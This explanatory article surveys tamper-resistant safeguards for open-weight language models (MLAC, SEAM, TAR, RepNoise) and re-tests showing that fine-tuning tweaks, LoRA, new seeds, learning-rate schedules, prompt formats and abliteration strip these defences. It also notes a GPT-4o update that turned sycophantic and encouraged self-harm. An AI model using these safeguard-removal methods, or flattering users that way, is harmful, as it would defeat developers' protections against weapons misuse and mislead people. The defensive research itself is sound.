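# Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models and how durable they prove in tests

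## Why open weights need a different kind of safeguard, and the first self-destructing model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and change. A short round of further training is often enough to remove the safety behaviour that the developer built in. Tamper-resistant safeguards are changes made to the weights before release that are meant to make this removal slow, costly or impossible. Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated the idea on a very small model in a 2022 preprint, and several groups have since tried to extend it to large language models.

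A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. These safeguards depend on controlling access, which a company gives up when it releases the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter for offensive pictures that users could remove by deleting a few lines of code. Released weights are also hard to withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more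 than three million downloads a month.

Open release also has benefits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), lists private hosting, a model that no provider can alter or retire, and safety research that needs access to the weights. But AISI also found that in mid-2026 the leading open models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, and that their safeguards barely hindered the testers.

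Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as such in July 2026. Many are tagged "abliterated", meaning someone has edited the weights directly to remove the model's ability to refuse. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) put the number of abliterated models at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. A tag is not evidence of harmful use, and the developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is the highly motivated few, but once one skilled person has posted a stripped model, everyone else only has to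 download it.

### Fine-tuning, refusal training and unlearning

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a much smaller dataset. In both cases, the training program compares the model's output with the desired output and computes the error, called the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

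Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model declines harmful requests. It mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker can fine-tune the model to comply without teaching it much. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. A closed model can also be exposed if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

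Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge by training a model until it can no longer answer questions on the subject. It is doubtful that this removes the knowledge. Unlearned models can recover it after fine-tuning on the original data, or even on material only implicitly related to it. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) take this recovery and studies of the models' internals as signs that many methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Casper and colleagues find that attackers have consistently been able to undo both refusal training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

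### What the attacker has, and what a defence can hope for

A threat model describes what an attacker has and can do. For open weights, it has to assume a capable attacker. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker has full access to the model, can change its architecture and training, and has enough harmful data to train it on. They exclude only attackers who can afford to train a large model from scratch, who wouldn't need someone else's weights.

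Rosati and colleagues define two grades of resistance to this attacker. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful fine-tuning pushes it past a harmfulness threshold that the defender has set. It has weak resistance if the attacker can get past the threshold, but only with more training steps than the budget allows. A defence must also leave the model about as good as before on harmless tasks and hold against harmful data that the defender never saw. An optional condition is that the model should still learn new harmless tasks at the normal pace, because otherwise people with innocent purposes would have a reason to break the defence.

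Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the only realistic goal is the weaker one of making removal onerous. Nguyen and colleagues pursue that goal with BECON, a method that flattens the harmful loss around the released weights so that each step of harmful fine-tuning gains the attacker little. Nobody has settled how onerous removal needs to be. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Since one successful attacker can publish the result, the budget to plan for is that of the most capable person willing to share, which is likely to be far larger than a typical user's.

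### Task blocking and the data-cost measure

Meta released its Llama model only to approved applicants, but the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues had this recent leak in mind when they argued that developers should assume attackers will eventually get hold of a model's weights. Their goal, which they call task blocking, is a model that stays useful for desired tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They call such a model self-destructing.

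Starting from scratch also gives them a yardstick. Their data-cost measure compares the released model with a randomly initialised one, meaning a model of the same design whose weights are still random numbers. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task:

E(n) = (best score reachable from the released weights) − (best score reachable from random weights)

"Best" means the highest score over all the fine-tuning methods and settings the attacker can try within a search budget, which is the same on both sides. The overall figure is the average over several values of n. Ideally it is zero or less, which means that downloading the weights gave the attacker no head start.

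In a hypothetical test, an attacker with 50 training examples tries three fine-tuning methods. Starting from an ordinary released model, they reach accuracies of 70%, 78% and 74%. Starting from random weights, they reach 57%, 61% and 59%. The measure is 78 − 61 = 17 points, which is how much the pretrained weights helped the attacker. If the developer instead releases a self-destructing version and the same methods reach 58%, 60% and 55%, the measure drops to 60 − 61 = −1. If the defence stopped two of the methods but the third still reached 78%, the measure would remain 17. Because only the best attack counts, a low result is reliable only if the evaluators searched thoroughly for attacks.

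An attacker can still succeed when this measure is zero. In the example, training from random weights still reaches 61%, and with enough data it might reach 90%. For attackers with plenty of data, Henderson and colleagues define a second measure, the amount of computation the released weights save in reaching a given score. They did not test this second measure.

### MLAC: rehearsing the attack during training

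Meta-learning, in the form used here, optimises how a model will behave after further training. Researchers had already used it to find starting weights from which a model picks up new tasks quickly. Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the method of Henderson and colleagues, turns the aim around and searches for starting weights from which one particular task is hard to pick up. Each round of training goes like this:

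1. The training program copies the current model and picks a fine-tuning method from a set that stands in for the real attacker's options.
2. In the inner loop, it fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a number of steps. It also trains the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate, so that the model faces a competent opponent.
3. It measures the adapted copy's loss on other harmful examples and averages this over the inner steps.
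4. In the outer loop, it changes the original model's weights in the direction that raises this average. In other words, it makes the attacker's result worse after the attack has run.
5. The same outer update also lowers the loss on the desired task. Without this counterweight, the model could fail at the harmful task simply by forgetting everything.

With K inner steps, the outer loop therefore minimises

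(loss on the desired task) − (1/K) × (sum of the K harmful losses after adaptation)

On a task with only two possible answers, a model that always picks the wrong one has a very high loss, but an attacker can swap the labels to get a perfect classifier. MLAC therefore fits the best simple correction to the attacker's output before computing the harmful loss, so that the defence gains nothing from flipped answers.

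The team ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a miniature version of the language model BERT, and a public set of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The model had to stay good at identifying profession but become useless for identifying gender, a stand-in for a government trying to pick out members of a minority from text. The team replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" because, with the original pronouns, a randomly initialised model identified gender with above 90% accuracy after training on just ten examples, which left pretraining almost nothing to contribute.

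After 50,000 steps of MLAC, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model. They ran 50 trials with different fine-tuning settings and repeated the search with six random seeds, each with a different subset of the data. They chose the settings using the full evaluation set, an advantage that a real attacker with little data would not have.

At every dataset size, the blocked model did about as badly at gender identification as a randomly initialised one. Plain adversarial censoring, an older technique that removes information from the model as it stands, had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned. It amounts to MLAC without the inner steps, which simulate an attack, or the output correction. The correction alone helped only modestly, so most of the protection must come from the simulated attack. The paper's most encouraging finding is that 16 inner steps were enough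 to produce near-random results, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. This suggests that a defender need not simulate an attack at full length.

The evidence on the desired task is weaker. The blocked model beat BERT-tiny at classifying professions from few examples, but MLAC had trained on that task. Henderson and colleagues take the result only as a sign that suitable starting weights exist, and leave open whether a blocked model can still learn other harmless tasks.

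The MLAC paper acknowledges several limits. The model was tiny. The defender must know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and collecting that data carries its own risks. The researchers had not tested stronger attackers who adapt the model by other means, such as adding small trainable layers. They also warn against over-confidence in the mechanism and expect attackers to find ways around some techniques. The task was to predict a two-way label, which is a much narrower target than everything a chatbot might say about weapons. TAR, published in 2024, adapted MLAC for large language models.

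### SEAM: making the attack damage the model

Under attack, a "self-destructing" MLAC model fails to learn the harmful task but doesn't break. Wang and colleagues trained language models that do break when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder, but the gradient still points towards the harmful behaviour, so an attacker can succeed with a higher learning rate or more data.

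Their method, SEAM, ties the harmful gradient to the ordinary one. When an attacker takes a small step against the harmful gradient, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

−(learning rate) × (harmful gradient · ordinary gradient)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is negative when two directions oppose each other. If they do, the change is positive and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks with each step. SEAM's training loss therefore includes the cosine similarity of the two gradients, a number that runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite), and training pushes it down. Doing this exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, which are out of reach for models of this size, so Wang and colleagues estimate the update from ordinary gradients at slightly shifted weights.

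The loss has two other terms. An unlearning term raises the loss on harmful data, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning and does more damage to the model in the process. The other term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, which also keeps it stable. In tests without the gradient term, attacks no longer hurt the model's general ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

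Before any attack, SEAM barely weakened Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. The model averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks with SEAM and 51.6% without it, and with SEAM it could still learn harmless tasks about as well. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on harmful data at five increasing learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is an automatic classifier's score for the model's answers to harmful prompts, and capability is the average score on the four benchmarks.

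| Attack strength | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, no defence | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model kept refusing under the weaker attacks. The strongest attacks made it produce strings of disconnected words, and its scores on some benchmarks fell to roughly chance.

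The defence depends on there being no attack strong enough to remove the model's refusals but weak enough to preserve its capability. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its capability stays above 30. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions, but some in their other tests did. When the attack used categories of harm that were missing from SEAM's training data, the weakest attack left harmfulness at 11.7 and capability at 49.7. One attack strength also succeeded on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (harmfulness 17.5, capability 40.4), and another on an eight-billion-parameter one (12.6 and 35.5). Without SEAM, the same attacks gave harmfulness scores of 27.1, 77.4 and 78.0, so the defence still reduced harmfulness considerably.

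An attacker can also keep looking for it. Wang and colleagues showed that a ruined model is very hard to repair. Long retraining raised one model's capability score from 24.5 to 25.8 at best, compared with 51.6 originally. This matters less because the attacker still has the downloaded file and can try a milder attack on it. Two attacks that used ordinary data alongside the harmful data reached harmfulness scores of 9.4 and 9.5 with capability at 44.6 and 50.8, a narrow pass under the researchers' rule. They leave to future work tests on very large models and attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving general ability. Other groups have since run their own tests of self-destructing models.

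One attack in the paper bypasses SEAM. Weight orthogonalisation, which comes from the 2024 research behind abliteration, edits the weights to remove the model's internal signal for refusing. It involves no fine-tuning on harmful data, so it does not trigger SEAM's opposed gradients. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time on the SEAM version. This gap is serious because, according to WYSU, abliterated models outnumber those stripped by other methods on Hugging Face. When Wang and colleagues further trained the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals, to make the signal harder to isolate, the success rate fell to 36%.

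## TAR: training a large language model to withstand fine-tuning

MLAC blocked one narrow classification task in a very small model. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, the University of Illinois and several other institutions applied its central idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion parameters. Their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, calls the method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They used it to protect two safeguards: withholding expert knowledge relevant to weapons, and refusing harmful requests. TAR protected the knowledge safeguard much better than the refusals.

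The attacker in the paper's threat model can change the model's weights at will but has a limited computing budget, for example 500 fine-tuning steps. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards without changing the weights. The final version of the paper dates from February 2025, after the team found errors in its first release and retrained the models.

### WMDP, forget sets and retain sets

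To measure weapons-related knowledge, the team used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the test covers expert knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, a component of it or close to it. Li and colleagues had some evidence that this works. Both before and after unlearning, the model they tested scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 biosecurity questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish.

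A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Some answers can also be guessed from the multiple-choice format. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models all correctly answered 405 of the biosecurity questions, about a third of them, without seeing the question. Random guessing scores 25%, but a capable model that knows no virology could use these cues to score higher.

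Unlearning needs a forget set, text containing the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, text the model should still handle well. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the scientific papers behind the questions and the retain set from Wikipedia articles. Their unlearning method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. RMU pushes the activations on forget text towards one large random vector and holds those on retain text in place.

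On Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, RMU cut the biosecurity score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The overall score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. In a separate test, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models. Researchers still use this set-up. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared a new unlearning method with RMU on WMDP, again with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

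### Stage one: Random Mapping

TAR begins by giving the model an ordinary safeguard that an attacker could remove. For weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues designed one called Random Mapping. Like RMU, it scrambles the model's activations on forget text. But where RMU uses a single random vector, Random Mapping assigns a fixed random vector to each token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit. Training then pulls the activations for each token towards its vector, in every layer of the model, by minimising

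1 − |cosine similarity of activations and random vectors, on forget text| + (prediction loss on retain text)

The first part reaches zero when the activations line up perfectly with the random vectors. The second keeps the model able to predict harmless text.

The biosecurity forget set covered much more than weapons. It combined about 7,600 passages on cell biology from the Pile, a large public text collection, with about 54,000 samples from a synthetic biology dataset. For cybersecurity, the team collected about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions. The chemistry forget set is private.

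### Stage two: simulated attacks

The second stage runs MLAC's inner and outer loops for 750 rounds, with simulated attacks of 64 steps. The training program measures each attack's result on forget text that the simulated attacker has not seen. The outer updates minimise

λ_TR × (average tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attacks) + λ_retain × (retain loss)

The tamper-resistance loss is low when the attacked model still fails at what the attacker wants. The retain loss is the model's prediction error on harmless text plus a penalty for drift in its activations on that text from their values after stage one. The two λ values weight these losses, and for biosecurity the team set them to 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention.

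An exact outer update would have to trace how a small change in the starting weights alters the whole attack that follows, which may be infeasible with billions of parameters. TAR borrows a first-order shortcut from earlier meta-learning research. It treats the attack as a fixed shift:

attacked weights = original weights + shift

The program computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at 2.5 is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the original weight by 0.3, from 2.0 to 1.7. This is an approximation, which would be exact if changing the original weights always changed the attacked weights by the same amount.

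A second way to reduce computation is to treat one long attack as several shorter ones. In a 64-step attack, the weights after four steps are also the end point of a four-step attack, those after eight steps are the end point of an eight-step attack, and so on. The program measures the tamper-resistance loss at points along this path and averages the gradients. These shorter attacks are not independent samples, but obtaining them this way takes far less computation than running each one separately. Even with both methods, Tamirisa and colleagues recommend at least eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for a model of this size.

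### Why high entropy replaced high loss

MLAC's outer loop directly raised the attacker's loss. In a language model, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token. It has no upper limit, so training that pushes it up can become unstable. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, they also found that the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded.

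For weapons-related knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all next tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its entropy reaches a maximum of ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76 when every token has the same probability. The attacker's loss is then also 11.76, whatever the text. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. The team describes the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, whereas MLAC's objective had mostly raised its starting point.

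The effect lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. When the same attack was run on a model protected by LLMU, an older unlearning method, the loss fell to the range where the knowledge returns in under 20 steps. When the team repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders, the loss stayed high for 500 steps and then varied from run to run. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this weakness. As the team lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the loss stayed higher for longer.

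### Results on weapons-related knowledge

The team attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two models in 24. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds, for 500 steps by default. The attacks differed in their data, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), learning rate and batch size. Some used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights.

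The table gives accuracy in percent. General knowledge is the MMLU score without the subjects related to the domain.

| Domain | Defence | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
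| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

On average, TAR held up far better than RMU. Attacks on the RMU biosecurity model recovered 88% of the undefended model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 22% for the TAR model. A version of MLAC adapted for language models did worse than TAR, scoring higher on biosecurity after the attacks (50.6%) and lower on general knowledge before them (49.1%).

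But Henderson and colleagues' measure of how much data an attacker needs counts only the best attack, and by that standard the biosecurity result is much weaker. In the attack-by-attack scores that Tamirisa and colleagues report, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% or below, including two that used a forget set not used in training. The other eight brought it to between 43% and 68%. The two LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62%, and two attacks at a learning rate outside the range used in training reached 60% and 61%. Since the undefended model scores 70.5%, the best attack removed nearly all of the protection using LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

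The chemistry and cybersecurity models did not fail on that scale. The best attacks on them reached 38% and 36%, but this still recovered about half of the undefended model's lead over guessing.

The individual scores are also evidence on whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. Two attacks used only text that the team had classed as outside the biosecurity forget topic. They raised the RMU model's score back to 68% and 60%, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model. The TAR model stayed at 24% under both attacks.

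### Results on refusal

To protect refusals, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt, as its tamper-resistance loss. The simulated attack fine-tunes the model on harmful answers. The outer update then lowers the DPO loss with a refusal as the favoured answer, so that the model still favours refusing after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this, and by the end the simulated attacks hardly ever shifted the model's preference away from refusing.

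Real attacks were much more successful. The team fine-tuned the model in five ways on a different dataset of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then tried jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard test collection. After the same fine-tuning attacks on both models, the jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model.

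That small gain came with a large drop in the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that another language model grades. The score fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even though the team had added a round of harmless fine-tuning to improve it. Before any tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 14.7% against the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues say they gave priority to the rate after tampering, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. One candidate, Representation Rerouting, let through only 1.4% of the jailbreaks before tampering but 84.8% afterwards.

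### What each stage adds

The team also trained biosecurity models with one of the two stages missing. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Training | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

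Almost all of the resistance to tampering comes from the simulated attacks. Without Random Mapping, however, the model answers nearly half the questions correctly before an attacker fine-tunes it. Random Mapping alone lowers general knowledge by 7.6 points, the simulated attacks alone lower it by 4.8, and the two together lower it by 12.6, roughly the sum of the separate losses.

Developers can preserve more general knowledge, at the expense of some tamper resistance, by lowering λ_TR, the weight on tamper resistance. With λ_TR at 1, the general knowledge score was 62.5% and the average biosecurity score after attack was 39.9%. With λ_TR at 4, those scores were lower by 7.8 and 4.7 points, respectively.

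TAR resists an attack much better if training included a similar one. Earlier versions of the method broke under a two-phase attack that combined harmless text with forget text. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks in training lowered the score after the full 500-step attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were two-phase attacks, and the improvement on them accounts for about 2 points of the roughly 10-point drop in the average, so the addition must have helped against other attacks too.

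Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses, including those to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates. The experiment does show that a developer can repair a known weakness before release. It gives less assurance about weaknesses that attackers find afterwards, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance.

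### Harmless fine-tuning and other limits

People download open-weight models partly to adapt them, so the team checked whether TAR models could still learn a harmless subject. They fine-tuned the biosecurity and chemistry models on economics texts. The biosecurity model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model's economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its WMDP score fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

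Economics is an easy case because it is far from both forget sets. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps the WMDP score low after an attack, the model's general knowledge is low as well. Many of the attacked biosecurity models scored 24% or 25%, which is consistent with this, because a model that had lost only its biology could still have scored higher by inferring some answers from the wording of the questions. In this respect, TAR is closer to SEAM, which ruins the model under attack, than to a method that removes only dangerous knowledge.

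The team considers the damage acceptable because they see preserving the model's abilities as the attacker's responsibility. But they warn that it can also affect harmless users whose data contains forget-set material. With a biosecurity forget set made largely of general biology, those users could include a laboratory adapting the model to its own cell research. The general knowledge scores leave out subjects related to the protected domain, so they do not measure any harm that TAR does to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology before an attack.

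The team also notes that they tested only fine-tuning, and that other ways of tampering with weights need separate tests. They add that simulating attacks takes more compute as models grow, and they did not try TAR on any model larger than the eight-billion-parameter Llama.

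## How small changes to the tests broke RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, Qi et al., a team from Princeton University and Google, published a re-test of TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. They chose these two because each defence's paper specified which attacks it should withstand and what would count as failure. The team mostly kept to those attacks, and varying details such as the order of the training data was enough to break both defences. Peter Henderson, a member of the team, was also first author on the MLAC paper.

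For TAR, the team tested only the biosecurity model, because the published results on refusals were already weak. TAR's developers released two versions of that model, and the results below are for the second unless stated otherwise.

### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out to remove the harmful information that refusal training leaves in place. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

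(loss on harmless text) + α × (distance between activations on harmful text and random noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)

The first term keeps the model useful. The second term pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise in every layer. If the activations became pure noise regardless of the input, they would carry no information about the text. The third term raises the model's error when it predicts harmful answers. α and β are the weights.

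The team defended Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it with BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. After this training, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most two points.

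Rosati and colleagues also looked for evidence that the information was gone. After RepNoise, a simple classifier using the model's activations was worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. When they kept the first ten layers fixed during defence training, the protection disappeared, which suggests that it depends on changes deep in the network.

The RepNoise paper acknowledged that higher learning rates and more data could defeat the method, as could harmful questions from a different dataset. It said that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

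### New random seeds

Training programs usually shuffle their data, and each random seed gives a different order and a slightly different model. The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the data and always chose the model's most probable next token, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi et al. turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. With shuffling off, they reproduced the original scores, so the published figures were accurate, but only for one order of the data.

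The team then re-ran three attacks from the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the best of five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, compared with about 70% for the original Llama model.

Repeated runs matter because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. Take an invented attack that succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five independent tries is

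1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A researcher who ran this attack only once would have a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold.

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem when comparing RepNoise with their own method, BECON. With a single seed, RepNoise did better than BECON under two of the attacks. They repeated both attacks with three seeds, and the share of harmful answers from the RepNoise model was 16%, 44% and 37% under one attack and 10%, 46% and 42% under the other. The first seed had favoured RepNoise most in both cases. BECON's results varied by less than three percentage points.

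### Different training code and schedules

Qi et al. also rebuilt the attacks with a standard training library from Hugging Face, keeping the same models, data and main settings. The rebuilt attacks worked more reliably against both defences, and the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one.

Errors in the original RepNoise code may be part of the explanation. The code computed the attacker's loss on every token, including the padding that fills short examples up to a fixed length, so some of the training went into predicting padding. About 75% of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack, so the team repeated the test with separate datasets. RepNoise again made no significant difference.

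A slightly different learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over a run, was enough to break TAR. One of the original attacks had worked only some of the time. With the new schedule, it succeeded consistently, and using the standard library improved it further. The new schedule required no noticeable extra computation, so even an attacker with the limited budget that the TAR paper assumes could have used it.

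### A different question format

The usual WMDP test shows the model a plain question and checks which letter from A to D it gives the highest probability. The first TAR model scored about 25% on this test, which is chance level. Qi et al. put the same questions into Llama 3's normal chat format and let the model write out an answer. GPT-4o or a human reader then identified which option the model had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. Adding only the start-of-text marker to the plain format raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%.

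The second TAR model stayed near chance in every format, so the developers had fixed this weakness. But the first model shows that a low WMDP score can be misleading, because the model still had much of the knowledge and failed to express it in the one format the test used.

### Side effects that the original tests missed

The second model had a new problem with harmless biology questions. When Qi et al. asked it 100 basic ones, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with strings of unrelated words and code fragments. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to another language model. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's.

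The damage extended to subjects other than biology. The table gives scores in percent. The team tried two prompt formats for each test and used the result more favourable to the model.

| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
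| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured how much the biosecurity safeguard reduced the model's general abilities mainly with MMLU, which requires only single-letter answers. The losses were much larger on the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests, which require coherent writing. Both TAR models also complied with more harmful requests than the original Llama did. Qi et al. suggest that the training may have undone some of the model's earlier refusal training.

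### TAR's protection depended on unstable training

To find out why some attacks on TAR still failed, Qi et al. plotted the attacker's loss step by step. The loss spiked within the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused oversized weight changes that broke the model, leaving the attacker to train a damaged one. They designed their new schedule to test this by keeping the early steps stable. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and most of the biosecurity accuracy came back.

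This explanation also fits Tamirisa and colleagues' finding that TAR models lose general knowledge when an attack fails to recover the blocked knowledge. If it is right, TAR relies on a common numerical problem in training that has standard fixes. TAR's training did not simulate attacks with the new schedule, so adding them might help, as adding the two-phase attack did.

### The knowledge was hidden, not removed

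Both defences are supposed to remove harmful information from a model. Qi et al. propose a simple check of whether they do. If a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on data without that knowledge should not bring it back.

RepNoise failed this check when fine-tuning on just 100 examples, none with harmful questions or answers, largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. This happened with two sets of examples. One gave the model a new, obedient persona, and the other contained ordinary instructions and answers that earlier research had picked out as likely to weaken safety training. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand such attacks, though they had noticed a small weakening after one harmless task and suggested that others look into it.

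Qi et al. fine-tuned the TAR model on text from the retain set, using the new schedule, and recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy. When Tamirisa and colleagues had earlier attacked TAR with the same kind of text, accuracy stayed at 24%. That could have meant the knowledge was gone, but it now looks more likely that their attacks damaged the model before the knowledge could resurface.

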